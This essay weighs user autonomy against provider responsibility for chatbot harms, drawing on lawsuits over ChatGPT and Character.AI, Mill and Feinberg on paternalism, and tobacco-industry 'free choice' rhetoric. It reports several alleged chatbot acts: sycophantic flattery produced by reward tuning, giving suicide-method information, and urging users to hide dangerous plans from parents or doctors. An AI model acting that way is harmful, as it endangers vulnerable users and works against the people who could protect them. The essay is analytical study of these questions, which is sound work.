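# User autonomy and free choice as a defence for harms caused by AI chatbots

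## Companion chatbots, the deaths that led to lawsuits, and what autonomy means

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI responded in November that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" had caused or contributed to the harm, as quoted in *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times).

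A reply of this kind is an appeal to choice, the claim that a provider (the company that develops a chatbot or offers it to the public) is not to blame, or is less to blame, because the user chose the act or the risk. The appeal can express real respect for people's right to run their own lives. It can also be a rationalization, a respectable reason given for conduct that had another motive, such as revenue. Because the wording can be the same in both cases, telling them apart requires facts about the user, the product and the company.

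Many of the disputes concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for that purpose, but people also come to use other chatbots as companions. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that the platform Character.AI presented itself as entertainment, whereas OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool.

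### The Setzer, Raine and Shamblin cases

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot told him to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts and did not direct him to a helpline. A federal court in Florida let her main product claims go forward in May 2025, but the case settled before the court ruled on their merits or on whether her account was true, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

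Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later wrote to it about his mental health. Most of the following account is allegation, set out in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025). His parents say that he told ChatGPT in December that he was thinking of suicide, and that it gave him information about methods. They say that it later advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt and helped him write a suicide note. Arshad reports that suicide came up 213 times in Adam's messages and 1,275 times in ChatGPT's, and that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The parents allege that OpenAI still let the conversation continue because it put engagement ahead of safety. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes a passage in which they contrast ChatGPT with "a trusted human", who might have urged him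 to get professional help.

OpenAI disputes this account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said that the parents had quoted selectively from the chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In its court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and pointed to risk factors from years before he used the product, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The two sides' counts can both be correct, because a reply can name a hotline and then continue with the subject. Only the transcripts could show how often that happened.

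The parents argue that the product itself was dangerous. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for design defect and failure to warn. In product liability law, a design defect is a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The family calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents allege he spent his last four hours alone in his car with ChatGPT, which his mother calls his "suicide coach". According to International Business Times UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*, CBS News Bay Area obtained a transcript in which ChatGPT answered his farewell with "i love you. rest easy, king. you did good". His mother describes a close attachment in which the chatbot took on his way of speaking and called him "bro". OpenAI offered its sympathies and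 said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people toward real-world support.

Shamblin was 23 and legally an adult, so his case is a harder test for critics of the autonomy defence. Few people would accept that a decision made in a crisis by a 14-year-old or a 16-year-old settles what a company owes. In Shamblin's case, critics need an objection that doesn't depend on the user's youth.

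He is not unusual among those who died. A California court has coordinated the Raine, Shamblin and other suits into one proceeding, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The same week the plaintiffs' firm Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two for people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT brought on psychosis. The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco in December, according to KQED's *Families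 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### How a chatbot's behaviour comes to be what it is

All these suits raise the question of how much of a conversation is the company's doing and how much is the user's. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. A first round of training on a very large amount of text makes the model fluent. Its manner comes mostly from a second round, which OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the Model Spec (OpenAI's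 public rulebook for its models) and whether users like the answer. OpenAI chooses the signals and decides how much each one counts.

A change in those weights can alter a chatbot's character within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their own good. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. The company later withdrew the update and called the release the wrong decision. The Raines also blame GPT-4o's sycophancy, though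 Adam's conversations began months before this update.

Users helped shape the model by giving high ratings to the answers they preferred. But no user chose the model that their combined ratings produced, and someone who rated a kind reply highly on a bad day was not asking for a chatbot that flatters its users.

Changing the system prompt alters a chatbot's behaviour faster than retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The company that offers the chatbot writes it, whether or not that company developed the model. OpenAI's first fix in April 2025 was to change the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began fully restoring the older model on Monday, which took about a day.

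A chatbot's memory feature carries notes from earlier conversations into later ones. The user supplies the content, but the provider decides what the software keeps and how the model uses it. OpenAI said memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, allege that ChatGPT stored details of his drug use and used them to personalise its recommendations, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

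Chatbots also have filters, which are programs called classifiers that score a reply and block it if it breaks the safety rules. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that filters sometimes let through content they should block, usually because the classifier underrates how serious it is. OpenAI also said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. People who talk longest are most exposed to that failure, and they are likely to include people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

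OpenAI has since introduced "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. These were internal tests, and OpenAI did not give the starting rate.

Users control what they bring up, how they phrase it and how long they persist, and all of these affect a model's replies, as Jacobs notes in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman in test of who is liable*. They can also adjust any personalisation settings the provider offers. But the provider sets the limits on how far these choices can affect the replies, and it can change those limits considerably. On OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August 2025 version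 of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 50% of the time and the October version 97%. OpenAI picked the conversations for their difficulty and graded the answers by its own rules, so the figures do not describe ordinary chats, but they show how much a company can change a model's replies in two months without any change in its users.

### How many people are in distress

OpenAI published those results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with its first estimates of the share of users who show signs of a crisis. The shares are tiny, but they represent many people because ChatGPT has so many users. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the Australian Psychological Society converted two of the shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that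 ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

| Sign in a given week | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

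The figures in the last column are the October 2025 shares multiplied by the later user total, the method the broadcaster NPR used for suicidal planning. The shares may have changed since October 2025. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure, that it accepts some false alarms in detecting them, and that its estimates could change significantly.

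These estimates matter mainly for whether a provider can claim that it did not expect harm. They do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any product with hundreds of millions of users has many who are in distress for unrelated reasons, and a chatbot may help some of them. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable provider would have expected that kind of harm from the way people use its product. Since October 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect some users to be suicidal. But Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin died before then, so the estimates alone do not establish what the company knew in their cases.

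### Autonomy, paternalism and voluntariness

Autonomy is a person's capacity and right to run their own life according to their own reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult name someone to be notified if the adult may need support. An adult who sets this up exercises autonomy because she decides in advance who should hear about her troubles, and she is free to decide that nobody should.

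Paternalism means limiting a person's choice for that person's own good. Soft paternalism does so only where the choice is not sufficiently voluntary. OpenAI has given the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that refused to plan his route until he had rested would be practising soft paternalism, because lack of sleep has distorted his judgment. (OpenAI's intended response is milder: ChatGPT should explain the danger and recommend rest.)

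Hard paternalism limits even a fully voluntary choice. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT from producing images of self-harm for every user, including calm, well-informed adults. The block is hard paternalism if it is meant for those adults' own good, but it is not paternalism if it is meant to protect other people who might see the images. Many rules have both purposes, so they are hard to classify from the rule alone.

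The line between soft and hard paternalism depends on how voluntary a choice is, meaning how far it is informed, competent and free of pressure or manipulation. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the plan for stopping, urged her to keep it from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have exposed it, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, she made the decision as an adult, but she relied on bad information while ChatGPT encouraged her to avoid the doctors who could have corrected it. The same decision after a frank talk with her neurologist would have been more voluntary, even if she had still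 died.

### Three questions that arguments about choice run together

On most views of autonomy, an adult may spend every evening with a companion chatbot instead of with friends, even if her friends think it is a waste of time.

A user has the right to prefer a chatbot to people, but whether a provider should offer her one that encourages the habit is a separate question. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to tell users who prefer it to people that it is meant to add to their relationships, not replace them. That policy doesn't take away her right, because a company can decline to make something without implying that nobody should be allowed to want it.

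If the habit leads to harm, who is responsible depends on what the provider knew, built and told her, as well as on what she did. Her right to spend her evenings as she likes does not settle the question, and neither does whether the provider acted reasonably in offering the product. Strict product liability, which the Raines claim alongside negligence, can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care.

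An appeal to choice typically starts from the user's right to decide, where it is strongest, and ends with a conclusion about who is to blame. To support that conclusion, it also has to show something further, such as that the user understood and accepted the risk. In the Raine case, OpenAI instead argued "misuse", claiming that a 16-year-old had used the product in ways the company had not authorised. That argument is about broken rules and does not depend on his right to choose.

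## The case for leaving the choice to the user

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult against his will only to prevent harm to other people. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," he wrote. Others may warn, argue with or plead with him, but the decision is his if he alone bears the consequences. Mill excluded anyone under the legal age of adulthood, so his principle does not cover Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine.

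### Mill and Feinberg on risks to oneself

Mill's main reason for leaving choices to the individual was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. Legislators have to act on general presumptions about what is good for people. Those presumptions may be wrong, and even sound ones may not fit a particular person. Mill also thought that people develop judgment by using it, so adults need the freedom to make some foolish choices.

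John Stuart Mill allowed an exception for people who don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall. Once he knows of the danger, he may cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) developed this exception into a theory of voluntariness in *Harm to Self*. He held that the criminal law should not stop a competent adult from running a risk that he has chosen voluntarily enough, even if the choice is unwise. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) wrote that the life at stake "belongs to him and to no one else". Mistakes of fact, pressure, strong emotion and haste all make a choice less voluntary. As the philosopher Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg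 and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was greater or more permanent.

Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* illustrates the theory with an imagined conversation. Mr Roe asks Dr Doe for a drug, and Doe refuses because it would harm Roe. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he has his facts wrong, and the state may protect him from his own ignorance. If he says he wants the harm, the choice is so odd that the state may presume something has impaired his judgment, until he convinces an impartial panel otherwise. If he says the pleasure is worth the risk, Feinberg would usually let him take the drug. Feinberg likewise thought the state should keep confronting smokers with the medical facts, and perhaps tax tobacco, but not ban it, because a ban would replace smokers' informed judgment of what is worthwhile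 with the state's.

Feinberg describes a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor each night and goes to work fresh each morning. His friends may be sad about it, but how he spends his evenings is up to him. An adult who spends every evening with a companion chatbot is in a similar position. Feinberg treated suicide differently. He wrote that the law must always presume that a desire to die is nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise, though he accepted that this can be shown in some cases. His theory therefore gives little support to a defence based on choice in Zane Shamblin's case, even though Shamblin was an adult of 23.

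Arneson thinks Feinberg's view is too absolute, even for fully voluntary choices. A seat-belt law interferes with drivers very slightly and may save their lives, while a theocracy may dictate nearly every important decision a person makes. Arneson calls it fanaticism to forbid all paternalism, however little it restricts people and however much good it does them. On his view, a chatbot could justifiably interrupt a five-hour conversation to suggest a break, even if the user knew exactly what he was doing.

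Feinberg argued against criminal prohibition, and he had no objection in principle to a cigarette tax meant to discourage smoking. His argument therefore does not rule out awarding damages against a chatbot company, because such an award neither punishes users nor forbids them to use the product. Defenders of user choice can fairly reply that companies remove features that could make them liable for damages, so users lose the choice anyway.

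### Treating adult users like adults

Sam Altman applied similar ideas to ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued him and OpenAI. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that conversations with AI should be private, that adults should be able to use OpenAI's tools as they want "within very broad bounds of safety", and that for teenagers, safety comes before privacy and freedom. He admitted that these principles conflict.

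He gave two examples of what freedom means for adults. ChatGPT does not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. In the second example, which he called much more difficult, ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a fictional story that depicts one. Neither option is available to under-18s. A novelist clearly has good reason to write about suicide, but a model has little to go on except the user's words, so a company that adopts this rule has to expect that some people in danger will call their requests fiction.

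OpenAI's internal phrase for the principle is "Treat our adult users like adults". Altman explained it as extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". He did not say whose harm he meant, but the plain reading includes harm to the user, which would make this limit tighter than Mill's, which concerns harm to other people. On that reading, OpenAI cannot answer a claim that ChatGPT harmed an adult user by citing this principle alone, because the principle excludes freedom that causes harm. The company would still have to dispute the harm or its cause, as it does in the Raine case.

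Altman's statements in October were closer to Mill's view. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He added that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems, could relax most restrictions, and would later allow erotica for verified adults. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to film ratings, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

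Altman kept an exception for content that harms others and said that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently from users who are not", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. That is close to Feinberg's position, but Feinberg wanted an impartial panel to decide whether a strange and dangerous choice was really voluntary. OpenAI has to make that judgment itself, about people it knows mainly through what they type.

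The principle is older than the Raine lawsuit, so OpenAI did not invent it to answer the Raines. In February 2025, OpenAI loosened its rules on sexual and violent content in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. The timing does not show OpenAI's motive, but Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan she thought the company had seen strong demand from users for this kind of emotional engagement.

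### One rule for hundreds of millions of people

Any rule ChatGPT follows about suicide or drugs applies to nurses, crime writers and grieving parents as well as to people in danger. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rulebook as a framework for respecting user freedom across an "incredibly broad range of queries". Mill's worry about general presumptions seems to apply especially strongly here, because a rule written for the most vulnerable user will be wrong for most of the others, who have no say in it.

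The variety among users favours treating different people differently. It is as good a reason to avoid blanket permission as to avoid blanket restrictions, because a permissive default also applies a single rule to everyone, including the sleepless driver in OpenAI's example.

Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances better than outsiders do also weakens as a conversation goes on. Mill's legislator has never met the man he wants to stop from drinking, whereas a chatbot with a memory feature may have stored months of what one user has confided. By Arshad's account, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages. If so, the company can hardly say that it had to treat him as a stranger.

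### Most users come to no harm

Altman's complaint about restrictions rests on how few users show signs of being at risk. OpenAI estimates that about one user in 667 shows explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A restriction on everybody would therefore affect about 666 people without those signs for each person who has them. Societies allow the sale of many things that are dangerous to a few people, such as alcohol, partly because of ratios like this.

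However, the estimate counts signs of distress, not injuries, and a user who shows no such signs could still come to harm by following bad medical advice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the investor Mark Cuban, who criticised the plan for erotica, said "we just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be". It is plausible that most users come to no harm, but OpenAI's figures do not establish this.

Even a rare harm can make a risk unreasonable. Feinberg lists five things to consider:

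- how likely the harm is
- how serious it would be
- how likely the risk is to achieve its goal
- how much that goal is worth to the person
- whether there is a safer way to reach it

The person taking a risk is largely the one to judge the worth of the goal, so outsiders should be slow to call the risk foolish. But Feinberg borrowed his list of considerations from a 1915 article on negligence, the law of carelessness towards others, and they also apply to a company deciding what risks to build into a product. The low probability of harm counts in the company's favour, but the seriousness of a death counts against it, as does any safer design that would have kept most of the benefit.

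The 666 unaffected users have good grounds to object if OpenAI stops its chatbot from discussing a subject with anyone, but much weaker grounds to object to a model that is just as useful and less sycophantic, or to compensation for the family of someone harmed by a defective product.

### Looking for harm means reading private conversations

Altman compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or a lawyer, and wants the law to give them the same protection. He says OpenAI is developing security features to keep users' data private even from its own employees. A duty to protect users from themselves conflicts with this privacy, because a provider has to examine what everybody writes to find the few at risk. People who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some may have nobody else to tell.

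This loss of privacy is serious, and it counts against sending every dark remark to a human reviewer. But Altman makes exceptions to privacy. Automated systems look for serious misuse, and OpenAI may pass the gravest risks, including "threats to someone's life", to a person. When a company's software is already checking for danger, privacy is a reason to limit who sees the results and what they do with them, but a poor reason to do nothing about a warning.

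Some protections don't require monitoring individuals. For example, OpenAI can train a model to flatter people less without finding out which of them are vulnerable. The comparison with doctors is also a weaker defence for the provider than it may seem, because a doctor who keeps a patient's secrets is still liable for careless treatment.

### Blaming the tool can deny the user's agency

Defenders of user choice find it disrespectful when accounts of chatbot harm describe the user as purely passive, as some do. They argue that an adult who quits a job or stops a treatment after talking to a chatbot usually has her own reasons, and that saying the chatbot really made the decision treats her as a child. Feinberg warned that adults treated as children will in time become childlike, because they lose the habit of judging for themselves. The objection is especially strong for people with a mental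 illness, since others may dismiss their decisions because of a diagnosis. Feinberg thought that even a largely nonvoluntary choice deserves protection unless there is good reason to think it dangerous, so a drunk or mentally ill man should be free to walk home along a safe street.

Assumption of risk, the legal defence that an injured person knew of a danger and accepted it, is the argument for user choice that bears most directly on who should pay. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, lists rules that deny defendants this defence among those that people justify on paternalistic grounds. An experienced climber who hires a guide for a dangerous route, knowing what can go wrong, has decided to accept the risk. If the guide is careful and the climber falls anyway, making the guide pay would disregard that decision.

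The defence covers only the risk that the person accepted. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes has accepted that an answer may be wrong, but not that a chatbot may urge them to hide a dangerous plan from their doctors. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT did this to her. If they are right, she was more like the Mr Roe who thinks the drug is harmless than the one who knows the danger and wants the pleasure. Taking her seriously as someone who acted for reasons would then mean asking where those reasons came from.

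Feinberg's theory is harder to apply to an adult who doesn't know the risks because he ignored clear warnings. His choice was badly informed, which makes it less voluntary. Yet it would be strange if his carelessness entitled him to more protection than a careful user gets. A provider that gave prominent, specific warnings has its best defence against a user like this.

### The right to receive what a chatbot says

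Freedom of expression protects audiences as well as speakers. Readers can learn from an argument even if a program wrote it, so defenders of this right need not claim that chatbots have rights. Mill thought that if people may do something at their own risk, they must also be free to consult one another and take advice about it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly holds, under the name of intellectual freedom, that AI should help people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". That wording still permits restrictions that have a sound safety reason.

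The argument for user choice is strong against any law that would bar adults from a whole subject, such as suicide, but weaker as a defence of a particular reply to a particular person. A library lends every borrower the same book, whereas a chatbot writes its answer for one user, based on what he has just written. His right to read about despair does not settle whether the company took enough care over an answer that made his despair worse. Whether the First Amendment protects the company from damages for a particular reply is a separate question for the courts.

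Mill hesitated over advisers who profit from their advice. He would leave gamblers alone, but could not decide whether the law should tolerate the keeper of a gambling house, who makes a living by encouraging them. He was firmer about sellers of strong drink. He thought they had to be allowed to trade because some customers drank sensibly, but that their interest in promoting excess was "a real evil" that justified the state in restricting them and demanding guarantees. A chatbot company that earns more when its users talk for longer has the same kind of interest. On Mill's reasoning, the state could place conditions on the company while leaving its adult users free to talk for as long as they like.

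## The case that "free choice" is used to shift blame

Critics of the appeal to choice say that when a product hurts people, its maker talks about choice in order to shift the blame onto them. Like the sellers of strong drink in Mill's example, the maker has a financial reason to defend its customers' freedom. Someone can hold this view without rejecting Mill, because an adult may have the right to smoke, or to talk to a chatbot all night, while the company that profits uses that right as an excuse. The best evidence comes from the tobacco industry, whose internal documents and sworn testimony became public through decades of lawsuits.

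### Two meanings of "freedom of choice"

*Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) reports that cigarette companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility". They preferred "freedom of choice", which in publicity meant liberty and the right to smoke, but in litigation meant that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. Friedman and colleagues also found that the courtroom meaning influenced the publicity, which came to shift responsibility from the companies to their customers. They wrote partly to help opponents combat the tactic, and they had to interpret what companies meant by the phrase, so their work is better evidence of a pattern than of anyone's intentions.

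The tobacco industry did not always argue this way. Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues (2014), in *Cigarettes Become a Dangerous Product*, examined news reports, legislative testimony and internal company documents from 1952 to 1965. They found the early debate "stunning for its absence of the personal responsibility rhetoric prominent today". The companies then mainly used the news to cast doubt on whether cigarettes were harmful.

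In *The Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry*, Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues (2014) analysed coverage from 1966 to 1991 to find out when personal responsibility became a major part of the industry's case. Industry representatives began to use such arguments regularly in 1977, and by the mid-1980s these were their main public arguments.

Tobacco companies also changed their arguments as the threat to them changed. Mejia (2014), in *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook*, explains that they called smoking a matter of personal freedom in the early 1970s, when governments were considering restrictions, although her study found regular use of this argument only somewhat later. By the 1980s, smokers and their families were suing, and the companies described smoking as an informed choice.

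This timing suggests that the companies used whichever argument was convenient, but it doesn't prove that they were insincere. A company that denies its product is dangerous doesn't need to defend people's freedom to accept the danger. Once the denial stopped working, even a company that believed in smokers' freedom would have talked about it more.

### What tobacco executives said about information

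A smoker can accept a risk only if she knows about it, and tobacco executives agreed under oath. Stephen Goldstone, the head of RJ Reynolds, testified that "the cards have to be on the table to exercise free choice". Geoffrey Bible, the head of Philip Morris, accepted that addiction limits a person's choice, though he disputed the Surgeon General's description of smoking as addictive.

The executives said that smokers already had the information. Andrew Tisch, the head of Lorillard, testified that he was not convinced smoking caused disease. A lawyer asked why a smoker should know something Tisch himself doubted. Tisch replied that there was "a tremendous amount of information out there" and that smokers could make their own decisions. James Morgan of Philip Morris would not accept that his company wanted customers to "rely" on its statements. He said they should weigh what the company believed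 against everything else they had heard since first grade.

This account gives smokers a duty to know the truth without requiring the company to tell them, which is hard to reconcile with an appeal to informed choice. A manufacturer that adds its own doubts to many conflicting claims may leave its customers less well informed, even though they have more to read. The executives were answering hostile lawyers, so their testimony records the position their companies defended, which may differ from what they privately thought.

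### How defence lawyers argue choice without the phrase

In 1994 Florida smokers brought a class action, *Engle*, against the cigarette companies. A jury awarded them $145 billion in 2000, but the companies appealed and got the class broken up in 2006, so smokers had to sue one at a time. In *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, Risi and Proctor used a computer to compare the two sides' language in 159 of these trials from 2008 to 2016. They had 318 closing arguments, with more than 10 million words from each side.

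The first measure, a frequency score, gives the share of a term's uses that come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, adjusted for the amount of text on each side. It picks out words that one side avoids. Because one talkative lawyer can distort that score, the second measure checks how consistent a difference is from trial to trial. For example, if a plaintiff's closing argument and a defence closing argument are picked at random, there is a 96% chance that "they" appears more often in the plaintiff's. "They" usually meant the cigarette companies. Defence lawyers more often said "he" or "she", meaning the smoker.

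Risi and Proctor argue that defence lawyers in tobacco trials chose words that left out the manufacturer's role. Plaintiffs' lawyers used "customer" almost 20 times as often as defence lawyers, who said "smoker". The plaintiffs' side also accounted for about 85% of the uses of "killed", while the defence accounted for about 83% of the uses of "passed away".

The most surprising result is that plaintiffs' lawyers used the phrase "free choice" 450 times and defence lawyers only 32 times. Plaintiffs often quoted a 1980 document in which the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, conceded that the companies could not defend continued smoking as "free choice" if the person was addicted. Defence lawyers still argued that smoking was a choice, but they did so by talking about the smoker's decisions, the risks he took and his ability to quit. They said that a smoker who had quit had never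 been addicted, and that one who had not quit had lacked motivation.

The companies' lawyers had worked out this approach in mock trials in 1983 or 1984. They found that jurors were more likely to side with the company if they concentrated on the smoker's choices, actions and history. "The well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff," the lawyers concluded. They also found that the smoker's relatives made excellent defence witnesses, because a wife who had begged her husband to stop, for example, could show that he knew the danger.

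Robert Proctor has testified for plaintiffs in cigarette cases, so there is reason to treat his interpretation with some care, though he and Stephan Risi made their data and code public. The *Engle* cases are also unusual because plaintiffs had to show that addiction caused the illness or death, so both sides were bound to argue about whether smokers could quit. A defence lawyer who discusses the plaintiff's decisions may simply be discussing the evidence. The case for deliberate blame-shifting therefore depends more on the mock-trial documents than on the word counts.

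### Why the double meaning works

The right to smoke protects smokers from the state and from anyone else who would stop them by force. A lawsuit over lung cancer is about whether the smoker or the manufacturer should bear the loss. If "free choice" is used to describe both, people who agree that smokers have a right to smoke may also accept that smokers should bear the loss.

Americans may be especially likely to overlook the difference. The Stanford psychologists Hook and Markus (2020) argue that stories about "free choice" and "personal responsibility" run through American policy, advertising, media and private attitudes to health. They think these stories lead people to blame and stigmatise the sick, and the country to reject policies that could save lives.

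Some smokers apply the second meaning to themselves. *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation* describes focus groups in which one man said he could not blame the tobacco companies "because I still have the ultimate choice". Another man told a woman who took the same view that she had never had the chance to choose responsibly, because she hadn't known what she was smoking. A third said he smoked because he liked it but resented being manipulated, and was asked how anyone with a choice could have been manipulated. Voluntariness is a matter of degree, not all or nothing as the question implies, so he could have had a choice that manipulation made less voluntary.

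A company can use a single message about choice to promote itself and shift blame to its customers. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* examines press releases and annual reports that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco published from 2011 to 2021. In 2016 British American Tobacco promised smokers "a choice of outstanding products across the risk continuum", a range that includes newer products the company presents as less harmful. The message presents the company as the smoker's champion, but it also implies that someone who stays with ordinary cigarettes has chosen the worse option and should not complain.

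OpenAI's description of users changes in a similar way between publicity and litigation. Its public principle, "Treat our adult users like adults", presents users as people to trust, but its answer to the Raines blamed the harm on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because Adam was 16, so the principle about adults never covered him, and because OpenAI alleged that he broke its rules, whereas the cigarette companies blamed people for using the product as intended. The critics' point still applies to the change in the user's role, because OpenAI leaves its own decisions out of both statements.

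### Individual and systemic explanations

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein describe a broader version of this habit. People using the "i-frame" treat a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour and try to help individuals behave better, while those using the "s-frame" look at the system of rules, prices and products in which individuals act. Chater and Loewenstein had long favoured individual measures themselves. They now think this was a mistake, because the results were "disappointingly modest" and the measures drew attention and support away from regulation and taxes.

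Chater and Loewenstein discuss climate change, obesity, retirement savings and plastic waste in depth, and say that corporate opponents of regulation have long promoted the individual frame. In a later reply to commentators, they suggest that companies "presumably" hope individual measures will be largely ineffective, which is an inference about motive. The psychologist Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, accepts their criticism and puts much of the blame on behavioural science's own preoccupation with human weakness.

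For chatbots, an individual measure would be a lesson in using AI sensibly or a reminder to take a break. A systemic measure would be a legal duty to test a model for sycophancy before release, or a change in the reward signals used to train it. A reminder relies on a tired or distressed person to act against what he wants at that moment, while a change in training protects him whatever he does. Reminders can still be useful and sincere, and a company can offer them while also changing the training. The critics' objection applies when a company uses reminders to justify leaving the model unchanged.

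People inside a company may come to believe its account of who is to blame. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid the self-reproach that would normally keep them from doing harm. They may claim that the harmful practice serves a worthy purpose, describe it in sanitised language, or compare it with something worse. They may also pass responsibility to others or spread it across many people, dispute the damage, or blame critics and victims.

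*Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) looked for these mechanisms in internal documents and public statements from four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (used to make plastic) and the industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. Each industry used all but one of the mechanisms. The material concerned the industries' research activities, so it is only indirect evidence of how companies respond to injured customers.

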